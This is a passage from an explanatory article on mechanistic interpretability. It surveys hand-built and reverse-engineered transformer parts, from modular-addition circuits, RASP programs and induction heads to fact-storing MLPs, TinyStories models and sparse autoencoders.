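In the Pizza, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are: on the clock face, it is 0.87 for 2 + 4 and 0.5 for 1 + 5. For 0 + 6 it is zero, because the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre, which lies on every line. With one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. To handle opposite numbers, the network uses several circles with different frequencies. It got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

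Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with settings in between. As they strengthened the attention, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and some may have combined the two. All the networks gave perfect answers, so a Clock written by hand would have matched a Pizza network's outputs without using its algorithm.

Most of the networks fit neither description, so even for modular addition, the well-understood ones are a minority of those that training produces. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers on clean circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed study of these arrangements for later.

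### Two explanations for one kind of network

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, because doing one rearrangement after another gives a third. Networks can also learn this group's multiplication table.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the angle-adding idea to groups in general. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement in a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. On this account, the network stores such matrices, multiplies the ones for its two inputs, and picks the answer whose matrix best matches the product.

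Later that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave a different explanation and claimed to have completely reverse-engineered networks that combine rearrangements of five and six objects. The networks divided the rearrangements into sets called cosets. For example, the 120 rearrangements of five objects can be sorted into five sets of 24 by where the fifth object ends up. To find where two rearrangements in a row send the fifth object, one only needs to know where the first sends it and where the second sends whatever is in that place. A network that tracks enough facts of this kind can identify the combined rearrangement. Stander and colleagues cited the disagreement between the two explanations as a warning about how hard it is to do interpretability well.

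The two descriptions are more similar than they look. In the simplest set of matrices, the fifth column shows where the fifth object goes, which is exactly what the five cosets record. According to Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Wu and colleagues reconciled the two accounts in 2025. Still, two careful teams had found different algorithms, even though they could see every number in the networks and understood the task perfectly.

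Jeong and colleagues then predicted, before any training, what such a network would learn. Each coordinate of the embedding assigns one number to each of the 120 rearrangements. From the multiplication table alone, they calculated two 16-dimensional families of such assignments, either of which would be enough to solve the task. They then trained 20 networks normally. The embeddings started with about 13% of their squared size in one of these families, as expected by chance, and ended with a median of 90%. When the researchers confined the embeddings to that family from the start, the typical network generalised after 150 steps instead of 64,050.

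Their predictions of failure were even more precise. When they confined a network to a family that can't distinguish all the rearrangements, they could calculate how many test questions it would still get right. In one such setting they calculated 149 out of 8,640, and all ten networks they trained got exactly 149. But the agreement in the ordinary runs was looser than the median suggests. Eight of the 20 networks ended with between 33% and 58% in the predicted family and still solved the task. All 20 also favoured the same one of the two families, and Jeong and colleagues do not know why. Gradient descent still set the individual weights, so the networks were only partly designed by hand.

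### From programs to transformers and back

Another way to make a transformer without training is to start by writing a program. RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. The "select" instruction compares positions, as queries and keys do, and "aggregate" collects information from the selected positions. Other instructions compute on one position at a time, as an MLP does.

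A RASP program can copy a string of letters with no repeats, such as "d b a c", in two steps. It first records at every position which letter came just before. Then it finds the position whose record matches the letter it has just written, and writes the letter there. If it has just written "b", it writes "a" next, because "b" came just before "a" in the original string.

Lindner and colleagues built a compiler called Tracr (2023) that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer without an optimiser, so whoever wrote the program knows how the transformer works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers have since assembled two collections of programs for Tracr, one of 121 that GPT-4 wrote and another of 86. The compiled transformers differ from trained ones in that their attention heads select positions outright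 instead of spreading attention in proportions, and they often have more layers than they need. Tracr shows that a transformer can run a given program, but not whether training ever produces a transformer that does.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for such programs inside transformers they trained in the usual way. The networks were small versions of GPT-2 with up to four layers, each trained on one task, such as sorting numbers or finding the most frequent letter in a string. An exact translation into a dialect of RASP always exists if one rescaling step in the network can be simplified without changing the network's behaviour, but the translation needs a separate variable for every path through the layers. For a four-layer network that found the most frequent letter, the translation was 16,201,616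 lines long.

The researchers then removed everything that made little difference to the network's answers and replaced the remaining matrices with simple named operations wherever they could. This left three lines that count the letters and choose the most common one. The program for a one-layer network trained on the same task shrank from 56 lines to an equivalent three. For copying a string without repeats, the method recovered the two-step program above.

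Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. Among the tasks where a network handled the longer inputs, they extracted a program for all eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of the 14 artificial languages. Where networks failed on longer inputs, extraction failed too, probably because those networks relied on many special cases that no short program could capture. The standard for success was fairly generous, since a program only had to match the network's response on 90% of inputs. In the program for sorting, one step remained a learned function, which the researchers interpreted from examples of its inputs and outputs.

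Two years earlier, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, had automated the step from network to ordinary Python. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers forward as memory. For a network that adds binary numbers, these memory states fell into four tight clusters, which stood for two bits: the digit to output and the digit to carry. The program then searched for the simplest formulas that linked one state to the next. With *s* and *t* for the current digits, the rules it found amount to this:

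- The output is 1 if an odd number of *s*, *t* and the carry are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are.

This is how children learn to add in columns, and chip designers call it a ripple-carry adder. Michaud and colleagues also proved that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers much longer than those in the test set.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when the memory states were too noisy to sort into clusters, or when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, as some did to track which number was most common. It also helped that Michaud and colleagues searched for the smallest network that could do each task and dropped any task their networks couldn't learn perfectly.

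Even correct code extracted from a network can be hard to follow. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, the first extracted program kept five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and updated them with rules that mixed most of them together. After an automatic clean-up of the weights, the extracted program was equally correct but just stored the last five numbers and added them, so a reader could see what the network does.

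### The smallest transformer that can add

In 2026, people competed to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos started the contest, called AdderBoard, after giving two AI coding agents the same instruction to train the smallest such transformer they could. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 test sums right, contain at least one attention layer and write the answer one token at a time. The surrounding program may not help with the arithmetic.

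AdderBoard lists hand-set and trained weights separately. In April 2026 the smallest hand-set entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, both with perfect scores. Zarechnev (2026) has since reduced the trained record to 57 in *57 Parameters Is All You Need*.

These figures depend on generous counting rules. A number that appears in many places counts once, and fixed encodings of position are not counted. *TinyAdder*, a hand-set entry with 36 parameters, also leaves out connections that only copy a value. Much of the knowledge is in the network's layout rather than in the counted parameters. In *TinyAdder*, attention shrinks tenfold with each step back, matching the ratio between neighbouring decimal places. A head of this kind that reads 2, 7, 4 (472 with the units first) gets a multiple of 4.72, so it combines separate digits into one number without having to learn place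 value.

The trained entries use similar devices. One generates the embeddings of all ten digits from three trained numbers that define an arc of a circle. The contestants chose much of the mechanism in these entries before training, so the optimiser's search is much more constrained than in a large language model.

Hand-set networks can be smaller than trained ones because a person can write down a solution that training might not find. But no hand-set entry had to reproduce a particular trained network, so a small score shows that somebody knows a way for a transformer to add, which meets the weak version of the criterion. Several hand-set entries also list coding agents or chat models among the tools used to build them, so in some cases it isn't clear how much a person knows.

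### What makes these tasks easier than language

People already had a short program that gives the right answers for each of the arithmetic and string tasks. They could recognise the carry bit in Michaud and colleagues' network because they had learned to carry at school. As Bushnaq argued, nobody had such a program for conversation.

The researchers also knew from mathematics where to look. Sines and cosines naturally describe anything that wraps around, and group theory supplied the matrices and cosets. Jeong and colleagues' prediction is not defined outside such tasks. It also fails when the group's elements reach the network through an ordinary encoder, because the predicted family then does no better than a random one. InceptionV1 learned from real photographs, but its curve detectors also have a symmetry, since a curve can point in any direction. Shah wondered whether language has an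 equivalent and, if so, what it would be.

These tasks require almost no stored content. A table of answers for two numbers from 0 to 96 has 9,409 cells. Gromov points out that the vast majority of possible tables follow no rule, so a network could only memorise them. Many of the facts that a language model has to store also follow no rule. Even when a short rule exists, a network may not learn it. For *n*³ + *nm*² + *m*, Gromov's network never got more than 1% of new cases right.

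Each network also had a single job. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one circuit, and a language model does many things with the same weights. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied, but they expect that short programs for particular tasks may run inside one. For example, researchers have found attention heads in real language models, called induction heads, that carry out the same steps as the two-step copying program.

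## How much of a language model can be built without training?

People can write down or calculate several parts of a language model, such as word counts and stores of facts, even without a short program for English. Researchers have measured how well some of these parts predict text or match what training produces.

### Counting with no limit on length

The table made from "I am Sam" counts pairs of words. An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the last token of a run from the ones before it. For a long time, *n* was usually limited to five, because the tables grow quickly as *n* increases. A table of every five-token run in a text of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes.

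*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit by storing the text itself instead of a table, along with a list of every position in the text, sorted in dictionary order by the tokens that start there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase is. Given a prompt, the program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the text, and predicts the next token from what followed that run in the text.

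With 360 billion tokens to count from, the program gave the actual next token in new documents a probability above one half in 47% of cases. A five-gram model did so in 29%. When the program could match at least 15 tokens, its accuracy was above 75%. It was good at finishing common phrases and long words such as "hippopotamus", but not at recalling facts. Because it only finds exact matches, it can't use a fact that the text states in other words.

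The program gives a probability of zero to any token that never followed the matched run, so a single such token in a test document makes its loss infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed its estimates with those of trained models. This lowered the models' perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) by up to 73%, and it helped even a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Counting evidently captures something that large transformers miss, but the low perplexity was achieved by the mixture, not by counting alone, and most of the mixture's ability to handle new sentences comes from the trained model.

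### Rules that skip words

A transformer can pay little attention to a word that doesn't matter. What comes after "the tired dog" may hardly depend on "tired". Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tried to describe this with a larger family of counting rules. A rule treats each of the last few tokens in one of three ways: it keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything. The rule's prediction is then a simple ratio of counts in the training text:

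$$R(t) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{pattern followed by } t)}{\text{count}(\text{pattern followed by anything})}$$

For the phrase "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows "the", then any word, then "dog", while another leaves out "tired" and counts what follows "the dog". With up to seven tokens of context, there are several hundred different rules.

Nguyen compared these rules with a transformer of 160 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each of about 22,000 tokens in new stories, he looked for the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, and checked whether the two had the same favourite next token. He also tested one fixed rule, which always uses the longest match it can find. The percentages of agreement were:

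| Tokens of context allowed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (longest match) | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Best rule that keeps every token it covers | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Best rule that may also use wildcards | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |

A different measure of closeness raised the highest figure to 79%. For a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

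Nguyen chose the best rule for each token after seeing the transformer's answer, and with hundreds of rules to choose from, some will agree by chance. The result therefore doesn't show that 78% of a transformer can be rebuilt from counts. A programmer would have to choose the rule before seeing the answer, so the fixed rule, at 56.7%, is the only row that describes a program somebody could run. Nguyen likewise calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, and leaves open how a transformer arrives at a prediction that resembles one rule and not another.

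Early in training, the transformer's predictions moved closer to those of rules with short contexts. Later they moved away from these and towards those of rules with contexts of six or seven tokens. So a model made of simple counts best resembles a transformer that has not yet learned much.

### A mechanism for a name that is new

No count of the training text can help with a name that first appears in the prompt. Suppose that a story begins "Anna Kowalczyk opened the door" and that, a paragraph later, the last word so far is "Anna". Most readers would expect "Kowalczyk" to be a likely next word. Transformers can make this prediction with an induction head, the mechanism that carries out the two-step copying program. Treating each name as one token, it works like this:

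1. In an early layer, an attention head at each position takes information only from the position just before. At "Kowalczyk", it adds a record to the residual stream that the previous token was "Anna".
2. In a later layer, a second head at the new "Anna" produces a query that matches any position with the record "the previous token was Anna". The key at "Kowalczyk" fits.
3. The second head copies the identity of the token at that position, and its output raises the score of "Kowalczyk" as the next token.

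The two heads must be in different layers, because the second uses what the first has written. A builder can specify both of them without looking at any data. She reserves one block of the vector for the current token and another for the previous token, and sets the query and key matrices of the second head so that the score between the current position *i* and another position *j* is

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} c & \text{if token } j-1 \text{ is the same as token } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

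With *c* = 10 and one match among 50 positions, softmax gives the match *e*<sup>10</sup>/(*e*<sup>10</sup> + 49), or 99.8% of the attention. If "Anna" has occurred three times, twice before "Kowalczyk" and once before "said", the head divides its attention two to one between "Kowalczyk" and "said". This gives the row for "Anna" in a table counted from the current text alone.

Small transformers learn in stages to predict tokens from the statistics of the current sequence. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained attention-only models on artificial sequences, each with its own statistics. The models first used the frequencies of single tokens in the current sequence, then of pairs, then of runs of three. Progress stalled for long periods between stages, but the models eventually made the best possible predictions for the task.

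### Building the heads in

If people can specify a mechanism, they can build it into a language model and see whether it helps. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues did this in *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), after studying transformers that had to learn small artificial languages from a few example strings. In one of these transformers, they found a head that looked for earlier copies of the last two tokens, whereas an ordinary induction head looks for earlier copies of only the last one.

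They then wrote the attention pattern as a fixed rule. An n-gram head gives equal attention to every earlier position that comes right after a copy of the last *n* tokens, and none to any other position. They put heads for *n* = 1, 2 and 3 near the start and near the end of language models with 340 million parameters, and trained the models on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. The heads lowered a transformer's perplexity by 6.7%, from 16.96 to 15.82 (a fall in loss from 2.83 to 2.76). Two models that use other mechanisms instead of standard attention improved by 4.2% and 2.6%. In the model that improved by 2.6%, heads that matched only one token gave an improvement of just 0.7%, so most of the gain came from the longer matches.

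People specified only a small part of these models. The rule determines where an n-gram head takes information from, but training produced the matrices that determine what the model does with it, as well as every other layer. The 6.7% measures how much the fixed heads add to what training finds by itself in a model of this size. It isn't the share of a transformer's performance that comes from matching n-grams, because the ordinary transformer could learn such heads too.

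### Embeddings from a calculation

Work from 2025 and 2026 goes further in one respect, because it calculates numbers that previously came only from training. The first case concerns word2vec, a 2013 method that predates the transformer. It trains a list of numbers for each word so that the dot product of two lists is high when the words often appear near each other. The lists also support analogies. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result whose nearest list is usually the one for "queen".

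Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a way to calculate nearly the same lists from word counts. Let *P<sub>ij</sub>* be how often words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and *P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>* how often they would do so if the words were in random order. In the simplest version, the calculation starts from a table with one cell for each pair of words:

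$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)}$$

The cell is 0 for two unrelated words, 0.67 for words that appear together twice as often as chance would predict, and −2 for words that never appear together. To get lists of 200 numbers, one takes the table's 200 leading eigenvectors (the directions that account for most of it) and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue. This is a standard operation, and with 10,000 words the whole job took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

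The lists calculated from counts in 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia solved 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, and word2vec, trained on the same text, solved 68.0%. Researchers had known since 2014 which table word2vec would reproduce if its lists were long enough, but they hadn't known which approximation it finds with short lists. The obvious approximation of that table solves 8.4% of the analogies, and an improved version solves 50.6%. Karkada and colleagues did better because they simplified the loss that word2vec minimises and solved the simplified problem exactly.

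Anyone can say what each cell of the table means and why the directions follow from it. The first few directions correspond to recognisable topics on Wikipedia, such as biography, government and geography, though the hundredth has no obvious topic. However, word2vec is not a language model, because it ignores the order of nearby words and gives no probabilities for the next word. Its lists resemble a transformer's embedding matrix, which is only the start of the transformer's computation.

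### The first weights a transformer learns

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for the later parts of a transformer as well, but only for the early stage of training and for models without MLPs. The simplest of these formulas is for the output (or unembedding) matrix. An untrained model with very small weights gives every token about the same probability. The first step of gradient descent therefore raises the score of each pair of tokens by how much more often the second follows the first than an even guess would predict, weighted by how common the first token is:

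$$B_{ij} = P(i)\left(P(j \mid i) - \frac{1}{V}\right)$$

Here *V* is the vocabulary size. In the "I am Sam" text, with one marker for both the start and the end of a sentence, *V* is 4 and "am" is the previous token in 3 of 11 cases. The entry for "am" followed by the end of a sentence is 3/11 × (0.67 − 0.25), or 0.11, and the entry for "am" followed by "I" is −0.07. After *s* small steps of size η, the output matrix is close to *s*η*B*, so the transformer first learns the counted table, up to a constant.

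The formulas for the other matrices combine *B* with two more kinds of count. One measures how similar two tokens are based on the words that come before them, which groups "happy" with "sad" and "excited". The other measures which tokens tend to appear anywhere before a given token in the text, which links "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "boat". The attention matrix, for example, gives a high value to a pair of tokens if the presence of one helps predict what comes after the other.

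Im and colleagues checked the formulas against a three-layer model they trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. With a small step size, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for every type of matrix. With steps ten times as large, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, the loss that an even guess among 3,000 words would give.

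A loss of 5.35 is still very high, so the formulas cover the stage before the model can write. Im and colleagues note that these features make only small differences to the text a model produces. A similarity of 0.7 still allows for important differences, and it does not show that a model with the calculated weights would reach the same loss. In Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model whose developers published copies from throughout its training, the token representations matched the theory closely at first and then diverged from it, starting in the earlier layers.

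### Writing facts into an MLP

Stored content is in some ways easier to construct than the general mechanism, because the builder knows the right answers in advance. In work on MLPs, a fact pairs a key vector, such as the one for "France", with a value vector, such as the one for "Paris". The MLP stores the fact if, given the key, its output has a higher dot product with the right value than with any other value.

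*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that can be worked out by hand. Each key has a 1 in one place, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the key (1, −1, 0) should produce the number 7. The MLP makes two versions of the key. For the first, it sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves (1, 0, 0). For the second, it multiplies the key by a matrix whose first row is (0, −7, …), which gives 7 in the first place. It then multiplies the two versions entry by entry and adds up the results to get 7. Apart from the zeros on the diagonal, each number in the matrix is the negative of a stored answer, and each key picks out a different one.

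Real keys are less regular, so the builder sets one matrix at random and finds the other by solving a system of linear equations. She can also store each value as a short code that distinguishes it from the others, which a final matrix expands into a vector of the right length. MLPs built this way needed between 5 and 150 times fewer parameters than those from an earlier construction, but about 20 times more than MLPs trained by gradient descent.

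By July 2026, an overlapping team had narrowed this gap. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use a formula in which all the stored facts contribute to every output. For an input *x*, with keys *k<sub>i</sub>* and values *v<sub>i</sub>*, the output is approximately

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i (k_i \cdot x)^2\, v_i$$

If *x* is the key for "France", its dot product with itself is 1 and the MLP outputs "Paris" at full strength. A key whose dot product with *x* is 0.1 contributes its value at a strength of only 0.01. These small contributions are noise, and they mostly cancel if the values point in different directions. As more facts are added, the MLP needs more neurons to keep the noise below the signal. The number of parameters grows as the number of facts times its logarithm, and no storage method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

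The best version of the construction, which fits its matrices to the keys and values by least squares, needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP. To test whether a transformer could use the constructed MLP, Garcia and colleagues fixed its weights, put it into a one-layer transformer, and trained the rest to find a key among meaningless tokens and produce its value. In this test, the constructed MLP needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained one. It had to score the correct value clearly above the others, because attention mixes in a little of the surrounding tokens and the MLP therefore never receives the exact key.

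In a further test with made-up facts about books and authors, researchers changed up to 10% of the facts by replacing the whole MLP with a new one. The constructed MLPs scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that covers the changed facts, the unchanged ones and rephrased questions.

This is the most complete construction so far of any part of a transformer that stores content. People choose every fact and compute the weights from equations. But nobody has shown that the MLPs in large language models use the same formula. Garcia and colleagues say their analysis covers only constructed MLPs in one-layer transformers. In a large model, earlier layers also have to turn a phrase such as "the city where the French parliament meets" into the right key, and no construction does that.

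### TinyStories as a test case

The stories that Nguyen and Im used make the problem smaller. Eldan and Li (2023) created them for *TinyStories* to investigate whether small language models wrote poor English because language itself is too complex for them or because ordinary training text covers too many subjects. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would know. Each story had to include a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from about 1,500 basic words, so that the stories would vary. The stories keep grammar and simple reasoning but leave out most facts, which roughly separates the general mechanism from the stored content.

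Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories from this text, and so did models with a single layer. Some completions from Eldan and Li's paper show what the extra layers add:

| Story so far | One layer, 21 million parameters | Four layers, 33 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Alice was so tired when she got home that she went … | "to bed with a big smile on her face" | "straight to bed" |
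| Lily likes cats and dogs, but her mother refuses her a dog, so instead she asks … | "her mom again" | "her dad for a cat" |
| Jane introduces herself to Alice and Jack and asks for their names | Jack says that he is Jane | Alice gives both names correctly |

The one-layer model's stories combine words that go together and stay on topic, but they are inconsistent about who is who and what has happened, as in the story of Caleb and the onion. Two-layer models write better stories, such as the one about the lazy bear. One reader found the one-layer stories worse than any child's, but could imagine a small child telling the two-layer ones.

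TinyStories models appealed to the people who replied to Bushnaq and wanted a model to explain in full, because they combine real English with small size. Encouragingly, Eldan and Li had already reported that some attention heads in their small models dealt with nearby words and others with meaning, and that many neurons responded to tokens with a clear common role in the sentence. People disagreed about which model to choose. One suspected that the one-layer model contained little more than counts of two- and three-word runs. Another preferred three or four layers, because a model with a middle layer might contain small circuits.

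Nobody appears to have published such an explanation, even for the one-layer model. The closest results concern other models trained on the same stories. Nguyen's transformer has 12 layers and a loss of about 1.11, and the fixed rule agrees with its favourite token a little more than half the time. Im and colleagues' model has no MLPs, and their formulas fit it best while its loss is still several times higher than that. (The two losses aren't strictly comparable, because the models divide text into tokens differently.)

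### What no hand-built system does yet

As far as published work shows, no program whose every part was specified by people can write even a page of coherent, original English. No one seems to have combined the available parts into one model either. Existing experiments place hand-specified heads and fact stores among trained layers. Someone could in principle combine calculated embeddings, hand-set induction heads and a constructed store of facts, and measure the model's loss on TinyStories without training any of it.

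The hardest part to build by hand would probably be choosing which details of a story matter to its continuation. When Lily's mother has said no to a dog, a good continuation depends on that refusal and on the cat mentioned before it, not on the story's other details. Nguyen could find a fitting rule for most tokens by looking at the transformer's prediction, but a hand-built model would have to choose the rule from the story alone.

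## What do sparse autoencoders explain, and could anyone build a model from it?

Someone who can't invent the missing parts of a language model could try to find them inside a trained one. Since 2023, one of the main tools for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list of features. Researchers have used SAEs to extract millions of features from commercial models, many with plain labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

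### More features than neurons

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who knows only that this neuron is active can tell little about what the model is reading.

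The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. The features' directions then overlap, so whenever one feature is active, others look slightly active too (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). This interference does little harm if most features are rarely active, because two overlapping features will seldom be active together.

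Suppose a network has to store three features (Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew script) in two numbers. It could space their directions evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). It could then read a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Active features, each with strength 1 | Stored vector | Arabic reading | DNA reading | Hebrew reading |
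|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic and DNA | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers its value perfectly. When two are active, both readings are half what they should be, and when all three are active, the vectors cancel out. If texts that mix Arabic with DNA sequences are rare enough, representing the third feature is worth the occasional error.

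Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They gave a tiny network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them in overlapping directions.

In that experiment, the researchers had made up the features themselves, so they could check the result against them. Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check against. Anthropic's researchers wrote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they were fairly convinced superposition is a useful theory, but that "it still isn't that tested". Researchers were still disputing the theory in October 2026.

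### How an SAE finds a list of features

An SAE has two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector *x* from the language model and computes a strength for every feature on the list. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction *d<sub>i</sub>* by its strength and adds up the results to get an approximation of *x*:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

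ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The encoder weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, the directions *d<sub>i</sub>* and the constants *b<sub>i</sub>* and *c* all come from gradient descent, which lowers this loss over billions of recorded activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The directions have length 1, so training can't reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

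Without the penalty, the problem would have many solutions. In the example above, the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both reproduce the vector (1, 0) exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first solution and 0.4 for the second, so training pushes towards the first, in which only Arabic is active.

The penalty can also make the SAE underestimate a feature's strength. For a lone feature whose true strength is 1, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + 0.1*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 0.95. The penalty also affects which features the SAE learns. When Arabic and DNA appear together, strengths of (1, 1, 0) reproduce the vector with a penalty of 0.2. An SAE with room for a fourth direction could use (0.5, 0.87) alone to reproduce the same vector, with a penalty of 0.1. It might then learn a feature for "Arabic and DNA in the same text", even though the network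 stored the two separately.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided the underestimates by dropping the penalty (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Their encoder keeps the *k* highest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so they choose directly how many features may be active.

### What the features look like

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP. They called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", because earlier work had explained one-layer transformers only when they had no MLP. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on its MLP activations and examined one with 4,096 features in detail.

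One of these features responds to Arabic script. This script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron came close to matching it. Turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it on after the numbers 1 to 10 changed how the model continued the sequence. The SAE was trained only on activations, not on their effects on the output, so these changes in the model's predictions are evidence that the model uses the feature.

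Bricken and colleagues chose this example because it was easy to check. For a broader test, one of them rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

The next year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the SAE was never trained on photographs. Other features respond to flattery, deception and security holes in code.

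For some prompts, the features reveal intermediate steps. Claude correctly completes "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". Templeton and colleagues switched off each active feature in turn to see which ones mattered most to this answer. The top five stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. The researchers called this a "somewhat cherry-picked example", and on some other prompts they found no interesting steps.

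They also wrote that they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied, and that they didn't know how they would recognise a complete list. They had no objective measure of success either, because they wanted features that people can interpret, and the training loss only approximates that.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from near the end of GPT-4. Only 7% of these features were inactive. But they reported that many features, especially those from GPT-4, had no single clear meaning because they responded to such varied texts.

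### From features to circuits

An SAE describes activations at one point in the model, so explaining how the model gets from one set of activations to the next requires a different tool. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as SAEs.

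Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to all layers at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With *a<sup>m</sup>* for the strengths of the features that read at layer *m*, the approximate MLP output at layer *l* is

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{m \le l} W^{m \to l}\, a^{m}$$

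They used these features to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. Each node is an active feature, an input token or a candidate output. Each arrow's value is the strength of its source feature multiplied by a weight, and the values of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. For example, a "Texas" feature with a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 1.5. If a "say a capital" feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.4 contributes another 0.8, "say Austin" receives 2.3.

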